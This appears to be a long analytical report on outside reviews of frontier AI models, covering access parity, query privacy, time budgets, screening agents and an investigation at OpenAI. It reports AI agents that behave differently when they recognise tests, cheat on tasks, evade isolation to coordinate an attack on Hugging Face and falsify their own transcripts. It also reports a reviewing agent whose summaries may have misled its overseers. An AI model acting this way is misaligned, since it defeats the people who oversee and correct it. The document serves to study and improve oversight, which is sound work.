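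All of these models had artificial faults. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted. They looked for surprising answers to mostly real user prompts, then edited the prompts to find the causes. For instance, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a small programming function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

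They then asked an AI predictor whether a given edit would change a given behaviour. Some predictors saw only the transcript, while others could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the three tools improved the predictions, and this held for predictor models from three companies. The tools often showed both the concept and the behaviour but almost never a causal link between them. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

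The study didn't allow steering, because a predictor that could intervene in the model would nearly have been running the experiment itself. It therefore measures the value of read-only access. For a question about ordinary behaviour, a reviewer would probably learn more from editing prompts, at one or two dollars per investigation, than from a feature dictionary she can only look at. To test a claim about features, she needs both, so that she can measure the features on inputs she has chosen. Goyal and colleagues likewise found only marginal gains from deeper access, but their simulated auditors could not adapt their queries to earlier results.

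### Access parity

In May 2026, Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) proposed a standard called access parity. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) defines it as giving outside evaluators access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators relied on. A developer could depart from this only by showing that the access is unnecessary or that an alternative works equally well. At minimum, outside evaluators would get the model's full written reasoning, intermediate activations, relevant tools, permission to fine-tune, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards.

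The argument rests largely on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Evaluators can check its written reasoning for remarks about tests, but they will miss any awareness it doesn't state. Apollo and AVERI cite Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found stated awareness at a rate of 0.8% and unstated awareness at 6.5%. If the two categories don't overlap, an evaluator who read only the text would miss about 89% of the cases.

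Anthropic's Jack Lindsey gave a similar total in a post quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic detects strategic manipulation features in Claude Mythos*. He wrote that the model showed internal signs of awareness on 7.6% of turns and mostly did not put them into words. The two sets of figures may not measure the same thing, and both are estimates because the tools can misread activations.

An experiment by Apollo and OpenAI suggests that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. When researchers removed reasoning about tests from the output of OpenAI's o3, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment required the ability to edit the model's reasoning while it worked. Anthropic suppressed internal representations of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and saw some increase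 in certain kinds of misbehaviour. An outside reviewer could not have checked that result without the ability to steer the models.

Apollo carries out evaluations for developers, so it has an interest in wider access, but the principle of parity still seems reasonable. If a developer needed steering to reach a conclusion, a reviewer will usually need it to test that conclusion. However, parity only entitles the reviewer to the kinds of access that the developer used in its own investigation. If the company's staff never trained a dictionary on the late layers, the reviewer has no right to one. Parity also doesn't settle who chooses the questions. A reviewer could have every tool that the staff used and still be restricted to applying it to 200 agreed conversations.

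### Keeping queries private

Free choice of questions is worth less if the developer can read them in advance. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that discussions of access usually concentrate on the developer's secrets, although evaluators have secrets too. Let $P_M$ be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_E$ the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. Let $P_E$ and $R_M$ be the same for the evaluator's secrets and the owner's needs. A mutual privacy problem exists when both overlaps contain something:

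$$P_M\cap R_E\neq\emptyset \quad\text{and}\quad P_E\cap R_M\neq\emptyset$$

In an interpretability review, activations could fall into the first overlap. The reviewer's prompts could fall into the second, since the developer's security staff may want to read them to check for misuse.

A developer that has seen a reviewer's queries can prepare for them without intending to cheat, because an engineer who finds a bad answer in the logs will naturally want to fix it. Suppose a model deceives its user on 8% of prompts of a certain kind. A reviewer tries 300 such prompts, and the developer then trains the model to answer those 300 honestly, without changing its behavior on other prompts. When the reviewer repeats the test, she finds no deception and concludes that the rate is probably below 1%. If she had used 300 new prompts, the probability of finding no deception would have been $0.92^{300}$,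 about one in 70 billion.

Training a model on old queries can also affect its responses to new ones, which may be worse for the reviewer. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues collected prompts that had made their model confess and trained it not to confess. Confessions then fell to nearly zero, even under the two unusual prompting methods, which had not been used in the training. The researchers wanted a model that was hard to audit, but a developer could produce the same effect by treating confessions as errors to correct. Interpretability queries reveal more to the developer than ordinary prompts do, because a series of requests for particular layers or features shows what the reviewer suspects.

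In August 2026, Google, AVERI and others reported a test that kept each side's confidential material from the other. Their joint report, *Double Blind Evals*, is summarized in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with unused prompts from a safety benchmark called AILuminate. Both sides approved the code before encrypted prompts and weights were loaded into a secure enclave, a machine that keeps data encrypted in memory and can prove which program it is running. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, then gave Google a confidential report. Neither side published a safety score.

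The report acknowledges weaknesses in the test. AVERI could not inspect some of the code because it was proprietary. Google's own services also signed and checked the proof of what was running, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. Encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. The test used a model that fitted on one chip, but larger models need many.

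Requiring code to be approved in advance seriously restricts an interpretability review. The reviewer can use as many secret prompts as she likes, but a new kind of probe would require new code and another round of approval. Both sides could instead approve a set of general operations, such as recording activations at any layer, fitting a linear probe and changing a feature's strength. The reviewer could then combine them freely without showing anyone which layer or feature she had chosen. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a frontier model.

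### The developers' case

Developers have good reasons to limit access. The weights represent most of the money spent on training, and a thief who copies them can use the model without any of its safeguards. Governments also regard the theft of weights as a security risk. Activations might help someone reconstruct parts of a model, and they immediately show the width of each layer. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better designs and training methods halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A competitor who learned one such method could save a great deal of computing power.

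Other information is sensitive for different reasons. Training data can include personal messages that privacy law protects. Details of the safeguards could help people get round them, and a "helpful-only" model will assist with dangerous requests. A review also takes up the time of interpretability researchers, who have to explain the tools and check what material leaves the company. In many companies, these researchers would otherwise be looking for faults in the next model.

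Developers may also fear that a reviewer will keep searching until something looks bad. The sandbagging game suggests this fear is realistic, since capable reviewers accused three harmless models with great confidence. In *AuditBench*, steering models towards honesty also often produced false confessions. A reviewer who runs 1,000 analyses on a sound model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, can expect about 50 false alarms.

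She can reduce this number and still explore freely by treating every alarm as a hypothesis, writing down what would confirm it, and testing it on new inputs. If the second test has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the 50 alarms will produce 0.05 false findings on average. She should also report how many analyses she ran, for the same reason that a developer should disclose how many dictionaries it trained. To keep the search relevant, the two sides can agree on the claim under review and leave the methods open.

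### Safeguards and what they cost the reviewer

On-site work lets the developer keep the weights on its own machines and watch who enters. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) called it the preferred arrangement but not yet feasible. By August 2026 it had become feasible in at least one case, when outside investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to MINT Research. But a reviewer who uses the developer's computers in its office has little privacy for her queries.

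Logging every query also conflicts with privacy, but the developer's security staff don't need to read all of the log. They could see the time, the number of queries and the amount of data leaving the machine, while the content stays encrypted. A third party could hold the key and open the log if there were signs of theft, or after the reviewer had submitted her findings. Under this arrangement, the developer might discover some misuse late.

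Output limits work well against the theft of weights. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the reviewer's machine can send out one gigabyte a day, copying the model would take 200 days, while graphs and tables usually need only a few megabytes. Raw activations are much larger. With 10,000 numbers per token at one layer, a million tokens take up 20 gigabytes, so the reviewer would have to analyze them on that machine. Apollo has proposed a similar combination of developer-controlled machines and restricted output for sharing models' raw reasoning. No output limit can protect a secret that fits in a sentence, such as an unusual training method. For that, the developer has to rely on confidentiality agreements and the reviewer's reputation, though such agreements raise the separate question of what she may publish.

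A query budget controls costs but can easily be too small. Karvonen and colleagues used 5 to 15 edited prompts to explain one behaviour. At 30 answers per prompt, that is 150 to 450 queries, so a budget of 1,000 would cover two to six unexpected behaviours. The budget should therefore depend on the method. Setting it in computing time would also be fairer, because running a short prompt takes far less time than training a dictionary. The reviewer should reserve part of the budget to follow up on what she finds in the first few days.

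### Managed access in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar conflict for decades. In 1997, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approved a model Additional Protocol, which countries can adopt to give inspectors access to places beyond those where the country has declared nuclear material. Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice and state their reasons in writing. If they are already inspecting a site and want to see another building there, the notice can be two hours, or less in exceptional cases.

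A country can ask for managed access to protect trade secrets or information that would help others build weapons, or to meet safety rules. Managed access might cover a piece of equipment, for example. The arrangements must not keep inspectors from obtaining credible assurance that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The country can also tell the IAEA in advance where it may want managed access, so the two sides don't have to negotiate each room during the inspection.

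A developer could follow the same rule by limiting how the reviewer gets an answer without preventing her from getting one. For example, if the developer withholds a feature's top passages because they come from private conversations, the reviewer can write her own passages and measure the feature on those. If no substitute would answer the question, she records a scope limitation, which means that a restriction kept her from evidence she needed for a conclusion.

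Nuclear inspectors also have something like open-ended querying. They can wipe surfaces with cloths and send the samples to laboratories, which look for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium that are very hard to remove completely. The inspectors don't have to guess beforehand which process took place in the room.

That last point makes the notice periods hard to copy. A developer could fine-tune a model or swap checkpoints well within 24 hours and leave no trace in the files the reviewer sees. The developer should therefore send her hashes of the weights, dictionaries and logs before she announces what she wants to examine. The developer could then have a day to prepare a machine and remove personal data. For a follow-up during the same visit, two hours should usually be enough.

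## How long reviewers have, and when

Developers usually decide how many days a reviewer gets. A day's notice uses up a fifth of the working time in a one-week review, but little of it in a three-month review. Developers also choose when the review starts relative to the release decision, when each artifact arrives, and whether the reviewer can return after a first finding.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, published a dated log of its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the later one was final. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint's results and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. METR had only two days between the bug notice and the draft,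 in what it describes as a two-week evaluation.

METR was testing what the model could do. Late deliveries would probably do more damage to an interpretability review, because many of its tests need several artifacts at once. Suppose the findings are due on day $D$ and artifact $i$ arrives on day $A_i$. A test that needs a set $S$ of artifacts cannot start until the last of them arrives, so the time left for it is

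$$T_S = D - \max_{i \in S} A_i$$

In a 20-day review, the developer might provide the model on day 0, the dictionary on day 10 and transcripts of known deceptions on day 16. The reviewer then has four days to test whether the dictionary detects deception, although the developer can truthfully say that the review lasted 20.

The start date matters because a finding can change a release only if the developer still has time to act on it. METR's draft reached OpenAI on a Friday, and OpenAI released the model the following Wednesday. METR judged the model low-risk, but if METR had found something alarming, OpenAI would have had two full working days to investigate before the release.

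A first finding is often only a suspicion, and the reviewer may need new inputs or another checkpoint to test it. If her access ends on the day the findings are due, she must either report the suspicion untested or leave it out. The developer can avoid this by extending her access, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it gave outside investigators six days instead of two.

### A time budget

Few published estimates exist of how long interpretability work takes, and the best evidence concerns circuit tracing. Ameisen and colleagues warn that training the tool can take considerable cost and effort before anyone studies a prompt, though later studies can reuse it. For each prompt, software draws an attribution graph and removes the less important parts. The remaining graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers then label and group the features by hand and test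 the result by steering. Anthropic's own summary of this research, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), put the human effort at a few hours per prompt, even for those of only tens of words.

The budget below is for three reviewers who each do six hours of concentrated work a day. The hours per prompt follow Anthropic's estimate, and the other assumptions are illustrative.

| Step | Assumption | Working days |
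|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Accounts, security checks, first queries | 2 |
| Checking the tools | Reconstruction, known deceptions, random directions | 3 |
| Sampling | Fixing the inventory and drawing the items | 0.5 |
| Hand inspection | 299 features at 20 minutes each | 5.5 |
| Circuits and causal tests | 24 prompts at 3 hours each | 4 |
| Follow-up | New inputs, another checkpoint or dictionary | 4 |
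| Writing | Draft, corrections, final report | 3 |
| **Total** | | **22** |

Inspecting the 299 features needed to test for a 1% failure rate takes about 100 hours. Testing for a 0.1% rate requires 2,995 features, which would take about 1,000 hours, or 55 days for the same team. The whole review would then take more than 14 weeks.

The 20-minute figure is the easiest to dispute. At five minutes per feature, the smaller sample would take less than a day and a half, and at an hour, more than 16 days. Ameisen and colleagues found that features responding to particular words were the easiest to label, while the more abstract features in the middle layers needed more work. A feature for deceiving users is likely to be abstract. If two people must judge each feature independently, the inspection time doubles again.

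The time reviewers need also depends on how well the fault is hidden. Reviewers spent 160 person-hours on the first phase of the AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, with little success. The team in the budget would need about nine days to put in that many hours. By contrast, one auditor needed two hours for Anthropic's overt saboteurs.

### Why short windows favour prepared examples

Suppose the same team has one week. Set-up takes two days, and the team cuts writing to one day. That leaves two days, or 36 hours of work across the team, to inspect 108 features of its own choosing. The team has no time to check the tools, trace a circuit or follow anything up.

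The developer also offers a set of prepared pages, each with a feature's label, its best passages and the result of a steering experiment. Checking a page takes five minutes and requires no access to the model, so the team can start on the first morning. The team could check 864 pages in four days, eight times as many features as it could inspect by itself.

The 864 pages provide no evidence about the rest of the dictionary if the developer chose them because they were convincing. Finding no errors in 108 random features would suggest a failure rate below about 3%. The pages would still look more impressive in a report, and a conscientious reviewer could choose them because she wants to cover as much of the model as possible before Friday.

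Charnock and colleagues describe a similar effect in tests of dangerous capabilities. With one to three weeks, evaluators mostly rely on public benchmarks and prompting methods they already have, and often find only obvious weaknesses. More documents don't help much if evaluators have no time to read them. Deeper access usually takes more time to use, so a developer that offers full white-box access for five days may be giving reviewers less than it seems.

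Reviewers can also rely on a developer's assurances where they lack evidence of their own. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max depended on several assurances from OpenAI, including that OpenAI knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR published summaries of these assurances and stated that it had not verified them. Verifying them would have required access to OpenAI's records as well as more time.

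### Recorded windows

Most public records of testing time cover capability tests or company safeguards. METR's records include two exercises, each three weeks long, in which people tried to defeat a developer's system for monitoring its own AI agents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used those models.

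| Outside review | Recorded time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR had access four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | One week, or less than a week, according to different passages in Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Ten days from METR's first access to its draft |
| Internal AI use at four companies, 2026 | Four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March (METR) |
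| Anthropic's agent monitoring, March 2026 | Three weeks for one METR employee |
| OpenAI's agent monitoring, October 2026 | Three weeks for one employee each from METR and Redwood Research |

These times are not fully comparable. Access four weeks before a release doesn't mean four weeks of testing, and three weeks of work by one person inside a company may be more useful than three weeks of remote queries by a team. None of the entries gives the time spent on features, dictionaries or circuits. Developers and evaluators could easily fix this by publishing a dated log like the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

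In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson referred it to the company's updated policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework. METR had four weeks with GPT-5 a few months later, so testing time has not steadily shrunk.

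### Can AI agents save the time?

Inspecting features is repetitive work, and language models can already do part of it. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but found human labels more reliable. No automatic method they tried could produce all the groupings they needed. A year later, *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* used a language model to group features based on their descriptions. The test questions about capitals required an intermediate fact, such as which state a city is in. The language model produced a group for that fact in 97 of 100 prompts, and its groups scored as well as human-made ones on automated measures of interpretability.

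The researchers in that test knew which intermediate fact to expect, but a reviewer looking for deception often doesn't know what the relevant step would look like. The automated scores are also weak evidence, because Heap and colleagues got similar scores from trained and random networks.

*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a LessWrong post, goes further and leaves people only a list of concepts to approve. Software then measures how features respond to related prompts and groups the features by behaviour. The resulting graphs for two circuits about capitals had replacement scores of about 0.53, so roughly half of the influence on the answer passed through identified features and the rest through parts the tool could not explain.

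Agents can also screen material for human reviewers. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, a monitor based on GPT-5 searched 385 test runs for cheating and flagged 27. METR staff read the flagged runs and confirmed cheating in 14. The monitor had caught 95% of known cases of cheating by other models. A monitor for deliberate underperformance had caught 79% of artificial examples, and all seven of its alarms about the new model were false.

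A reviewer could use a screening agent to check far more labels than she could read. Suppose it catches a fraction $c$ of the bad labels and people recheck only the features it flags. If a fraction $p$ of all labels is bad, each random draw now exposes a bad one with probability $cp$ instead of $p$. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the sample must satisfy

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-cp)}$$

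For $p = 0.1\%$, the agent must screen 3,152 features if it catches 95% of bad labels and 3,791 if it catches 79%, compared with 2,995 for a perfect reader. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the good labels, the three reviewers must recheck about 160 to 190 features, which takes them three to four days instead of 55.

So an agent can miss a fair number of errors and still save most of the review time, as long as it misses them at random. The danger is that it may never catch a certain kind of error. For example, if the same language model wrote the labels and checks them, it may make the same mistake twice, and screening a million features would not reveal it. People should also inspect a random sample of the features that the agent passed. Inspecting another 299 would take 5.5 days and would probably reveal any kind of missed error that affects at least 1% of them, bringing the total to only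 about nine days.

The reviewer can measure the agent's catch rate by planting wrong labels among the real ones, but she has to keep the answers out of its reach. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A screening agent that got the answers this way would appear to catch every planted error.

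The cheating also made METR's results hard to interpret. METR measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and METR considers neither figure robust. Agents can finish thousands of runs quickly, but people may still need to decide how to interpret results like these.

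Even if agents did all the inspection and circuit tracing instantly, the remaining work would still take 12.5 of the 22 budgeted days. Some of the follow-up could be automated too, but Anthropic's auditing agent tended to fixate on its early ideas, so people would still need to decide which leads to pursue.

### Deadlines, minimum windows and clocks

Developers have good reasons to want a deadline. Every week of delay costs sales, and a competitor may release its model in the meantime. Delay can also hold back safety improvements in the new version. Longer reviews need more supervision by the developer's staff. Charnock and colleagues also note that a model may change so much over 20 business days that the developer releases something different from what the reviewers examined.

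Findings can also arrive late. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report on 20 October and 5 November. By then Anthropic had released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. A new release may make a company-wide risk assessment less out of date than a claim about one checkpoint's features.

A fixed minimum is the simplest protection against a very short review window. Charnock and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for reviews with black-box or grey-box access, and more than 20 for white-box access. Most of the interpretability work in the budget would need the longer period. The EU's Code of Practice also considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. A minimum is easy to check, and if it binds every developer, none can gain an advantage by giving reviewers less time.

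But a fixed minimum can be too long for a small update. Giving METR 20 business days from the bug notice on 12 November 2025 would have extended its review to around 10 December, three weeks after the actual release. METR considered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk, incremental improvement, so the delay would have been hard to justify. The minimum could instead depend on how much the model has changed and how much the release decision relies on the claim under review.

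A minimum counted from first access also allows the developer to deliver the dictionary on day 18. To prevent this, both sides can agree on a list of artifacts and start the clock once the reviewer has confirmed that everything on it opens and works. She should have to report missing items within a day or two, so that she can't delay the start indefinitely. If the developer replaces the checkpoint, the clock restarts for the tests that depend on it. Under these rules, the developer has a reason to deliver early, because late files would postpone its own release.

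Regulators in other fields avoid losing review time while companies respond to their requests. The European Medicines Agency has up to 210 days to assess a new medicine, but it stops the count while the company prepares answers to its questions. In US merger reviews, when the authorities request more documents, the waiting period generally runs until 30 days after the companies have substantially complied.

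Continuous review would separate most of the work from the release schedule. METR designed its Frontier Risk Report as an assessment of companies, to be repeated periodically whether or not they are releasing a model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists another such exercise from August to October 2026. METR also wants to know whether training is teaching models to evade the developer's monitoring. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, it says a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot establish this, because the answer requires deep access to internal systems.

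With continuing access, the reviewers could do most of their work before the release candidate exists. Repeating the important tests on the candidate would then take the team in the budget about a week: one day to check the tools, one to rerun the conversations, two for follow-up and one to write. The week would start once the candidate and an updated dictionary were both available. If the results differed substantially from the earlier ones, the reviewers would get more time. For most releases, this seems better than waiting a month each time for a review that starts from scratch.

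Its weakness is that the reviewer comes to depend on a lasting relationship with the developer. METR acknowledges that the need for good working relationships affected its pilot with the four companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also let participants withdraw without public notice until they approved the use of their non-public information. A company that disliked the early findings could therefore have withdrawn without readers of the report knowing.

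## What recent outside reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic were shown

The best-documented recent case of outsiders working inside an AI company also depended on a good relationship with the company. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI then invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to investigate on its premises.

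*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail, including how OpenAI chose the data. The investigators studied transcripts, messages and the agents' written reasoning, but not dictionaries, circuits or activations, so this was not an interpretability review. An interpretability reviewer would still have to negotiate most of the same terms.

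### The terms of the OpenAI investigation

On 29 July the two sides agreed that the investigators would ask seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the benchmark contributed to their behaviour. The first six resembled questions METR had proposed publicly the day before, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

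A developer can influence what a review emphasizes even by adding a reasonable question. The seventh question was fair, though it could shift some of the blame from the model to the test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and the investigators concluded that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

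OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It said the window began when a model first gained administrator rights on the internal software store that the agents later used for their messages, and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The investigators could check the end date against the transcripts and Hugging Face's own account, but not the start date, because that was out of scope. OpenAI had already said in a public talk that agents had used unauthorized message boards during training since May and that they went on compromising its own systems after 13 July, but the window excluded both.

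About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and the investigators could not query it. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. The investigators could read what the model had written, but they could not change an instruction and see whether it behaved differently. They also could not have recorded its activations or trained a dictionary on them. The encrypted weights still exist, so OpenAI could in principle restore the model on an isolated machine for a supervised review.

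The investigators could not directly access OpenAI's infrastructure, but they could request more data and interview staff, and they spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models worth roughly $400,000.

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. The public report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is a helpful safeguard because readers can't see the redacted material but can learn whether the investigators thought it mattered.

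### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The investigators were originally due to spend two days on the premises. When they arrived on the evening of 29 July, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts that it had selected and a reconstruction of about 150,000 entries from the agents' main message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI added about 200 selected transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, which reached them late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, because they had little time with the larger datasets and did not know how OpenAI had put them together or what was missing.

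On 3 August the reviewers proposed a broader set of data that would show whether they had seen all the relevant activity. They also offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue without it, saying the full data would take much longer to assemble, and invited the reviewers back for 5 and 6 August.

During this second visit, the investigators learned that OpenAI had chosen the roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face or of the vulnerabilities the agents had used. Such a search is a sensible way to find attackers quickly, but it doesn't show how many it misses.

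To estimate how much of the relevant activity their transcripts covered, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack. The investigators found the agents behind only three of those among their transcripts, and OpenAI later found three more. Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate, so OpenAI repeated the exercise with 2,000 messages, of which about 300 were clearly about the attack. It traced a quarter of these to the transcripts it had selected and supplied. Allowing for some it had missed, those transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

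After four days of work, the investigators had seen less than a third of what they were investigating. They better understood how the agents reasoned about ethical limits and what kinds of messages the agents exchanged, but were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was.

OpenAI invited the investigators back once more, for 15 and 16 August. This time it supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search, similar to one they had proposed. The search returned every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's name followed by the two letters that agents usually put at the start of their messages. The investigators now had about 1,300 transcripts in total, because this set partly overlapped with the earlier one.

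The investigators repeated their check with another 100 random messages. They found the exact action that had produced the message for 93 of them and the agent that had probably written it for six more. They could not trace the remaining one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it, because many transcripts had gaps or ended early. The sample alone doesn't quite support "well over 95%", since one miss in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 95%. The check also sampled only messages from the board, so it could not reveal agents that had communicated only by other means. The investigators found other channels, but judged that these carried a small minority of the messages.

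The larger dataset changed the investigators' findings considerably. They could now see who had written and read each message, so they could reconstruct the large collective projects in order. They also discovered that agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this completely, but a new search found at least 96 transcripts with clear examples, all of them small tests. And they learned that a name they had taken for a phase of a project usually referred to a single agent that had organized much of the work.

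The investigation was planned to last two days. If it had ended then, the public report would have wrongly described one of the main organizers as a stage in a plan. There is no sign that anyone hid evidence.

A reviewer of a dictionary could use the same kind of check. Suppose the developer supplies 300 features it considers relevant to deception. The reviewer collects 100 cases of deception that the developer did not use to choose those features, and counts how many activate at least one of the 300. If only 30 do, she knows the selection is badly incomplete without having to examine any labels.

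On the third visit, the investigators had access to the full set of transcripts, which solved the problem of selection but made the shortage of time worse. They had two days with the set, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They delegated most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the attackers. OpenAI raised the processing limit tenfold between the first visit and the third, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators did not have time to make much use of the results from three of the twelve automated searches through the full set.

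Wijk and colleagues describe these agents as often unreliable. In one case, an agent summarized an attempt to slip malicious code into Hugging Face's systems without making clear that the attempt was malicious and deceptive. The investigators suspect that summaries like this made their overall picture too charitable, and they could not rule out that the model had misled them deliberately. They also say that without AI help, an investigation of this size would have been completely infeasible in the time they had.

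### What METR had said a full investigation needs

METR had published its own standard on 28 July, one day before it agreed to OpenAI's terms. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log incidents in which agents act against their users' intentions, and wants independent researchers to lead, or at least review in depth, the investigations of the worst ones. The table compares that proposal with what happened in August.

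| METR's proposal, July 2026 | Investigation at OpenAI, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Establish which models acted, how they reasoned, and whether they deceived or colluded | In scope |
| Establish which safeguards were active | Noted in part; their effectiveness was out of scope |
| Ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances | Out of scope |
| Trace the behaviour to its origins in training | Out of scope |
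| Assess whether the developer's fixes would work | Out of scope |
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
| Read complete transcripts | Nearly complete by the third visit |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Not among the data supplied; incidents in training were out of scope |
| Take weeks or months | Six days on the premises |

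The questions in scope are mostly about what happened, and can be answered from good records. Experiments on the model and access to its training data are needed for the excluded questions of why it happened and whether it could happen again or be worse. For even more thorough investigations, METR suggested removing parts of the training data and retraining the model to see whether the behaviour disappears.

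The excluded questions are also the ones for which interpretability would be most useful. If a developer claimed that a particular feature caused the agents to join the attack, a reviewer could test the claim by suppressing that feature and rerunning the tasks, which transcripts alone would not allow.

METR had allowed for narrower first investigations to give the public basic facts sooner, and the August investigation is best understood as one of these. Its results appeared on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement. OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way when the investigators did their work. A full investigation could have taken until the end of the year, and the basic facts were useful to other developers in the meantime.

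### How independent was it?

Critics objected that the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. They said the investigators could not examine whether the incident was part of a pattern, could not experiment on the model that had done most of the damage, and had to rely on a model from the same family as the attackers to read the evidence. Some refused to call the work independent because OpenAI could redact the text and would decide whether to invite anyone again. The critics mainly objected to OpenAI's terms, and some praised what the investigators had achieved under those terms.

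The investigators were much more positive about their access. They called the exercise "an excellent precedent" and thanked OpenAI's staff for answering questions at a very busy time. They especially valued being brought in early and receiving more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

The investigators write that they knew a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. OpenAI commented on drafts or redacted them four times in August, and its feedback extended to structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before both reports were published on the same day, so they could not say whether they agreed with it.

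The critics are right about the scope, but the record doesn't support the strongest version of their complaint. OpenAI repeated a calculation that made its own data look inadequate, found that the investigators were right, and supplied better data. A company that wanted only a favourable report could have stopped after the first visit. Even so, the investigators had no right to a second or third visit. OpenAI invited them back, and their findings improved because it let them continue.

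### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

At OpenAI, the investigators built their own account from raw records. In its work with Anthropic, METR starts from risk reports the company has already written, in which Anthropic argues that the risk from its models is low and cites evidence for each step. METR then judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic defines sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR received a draft on 20 August 2025, more than nine weeks before the 26 October version it assessed.

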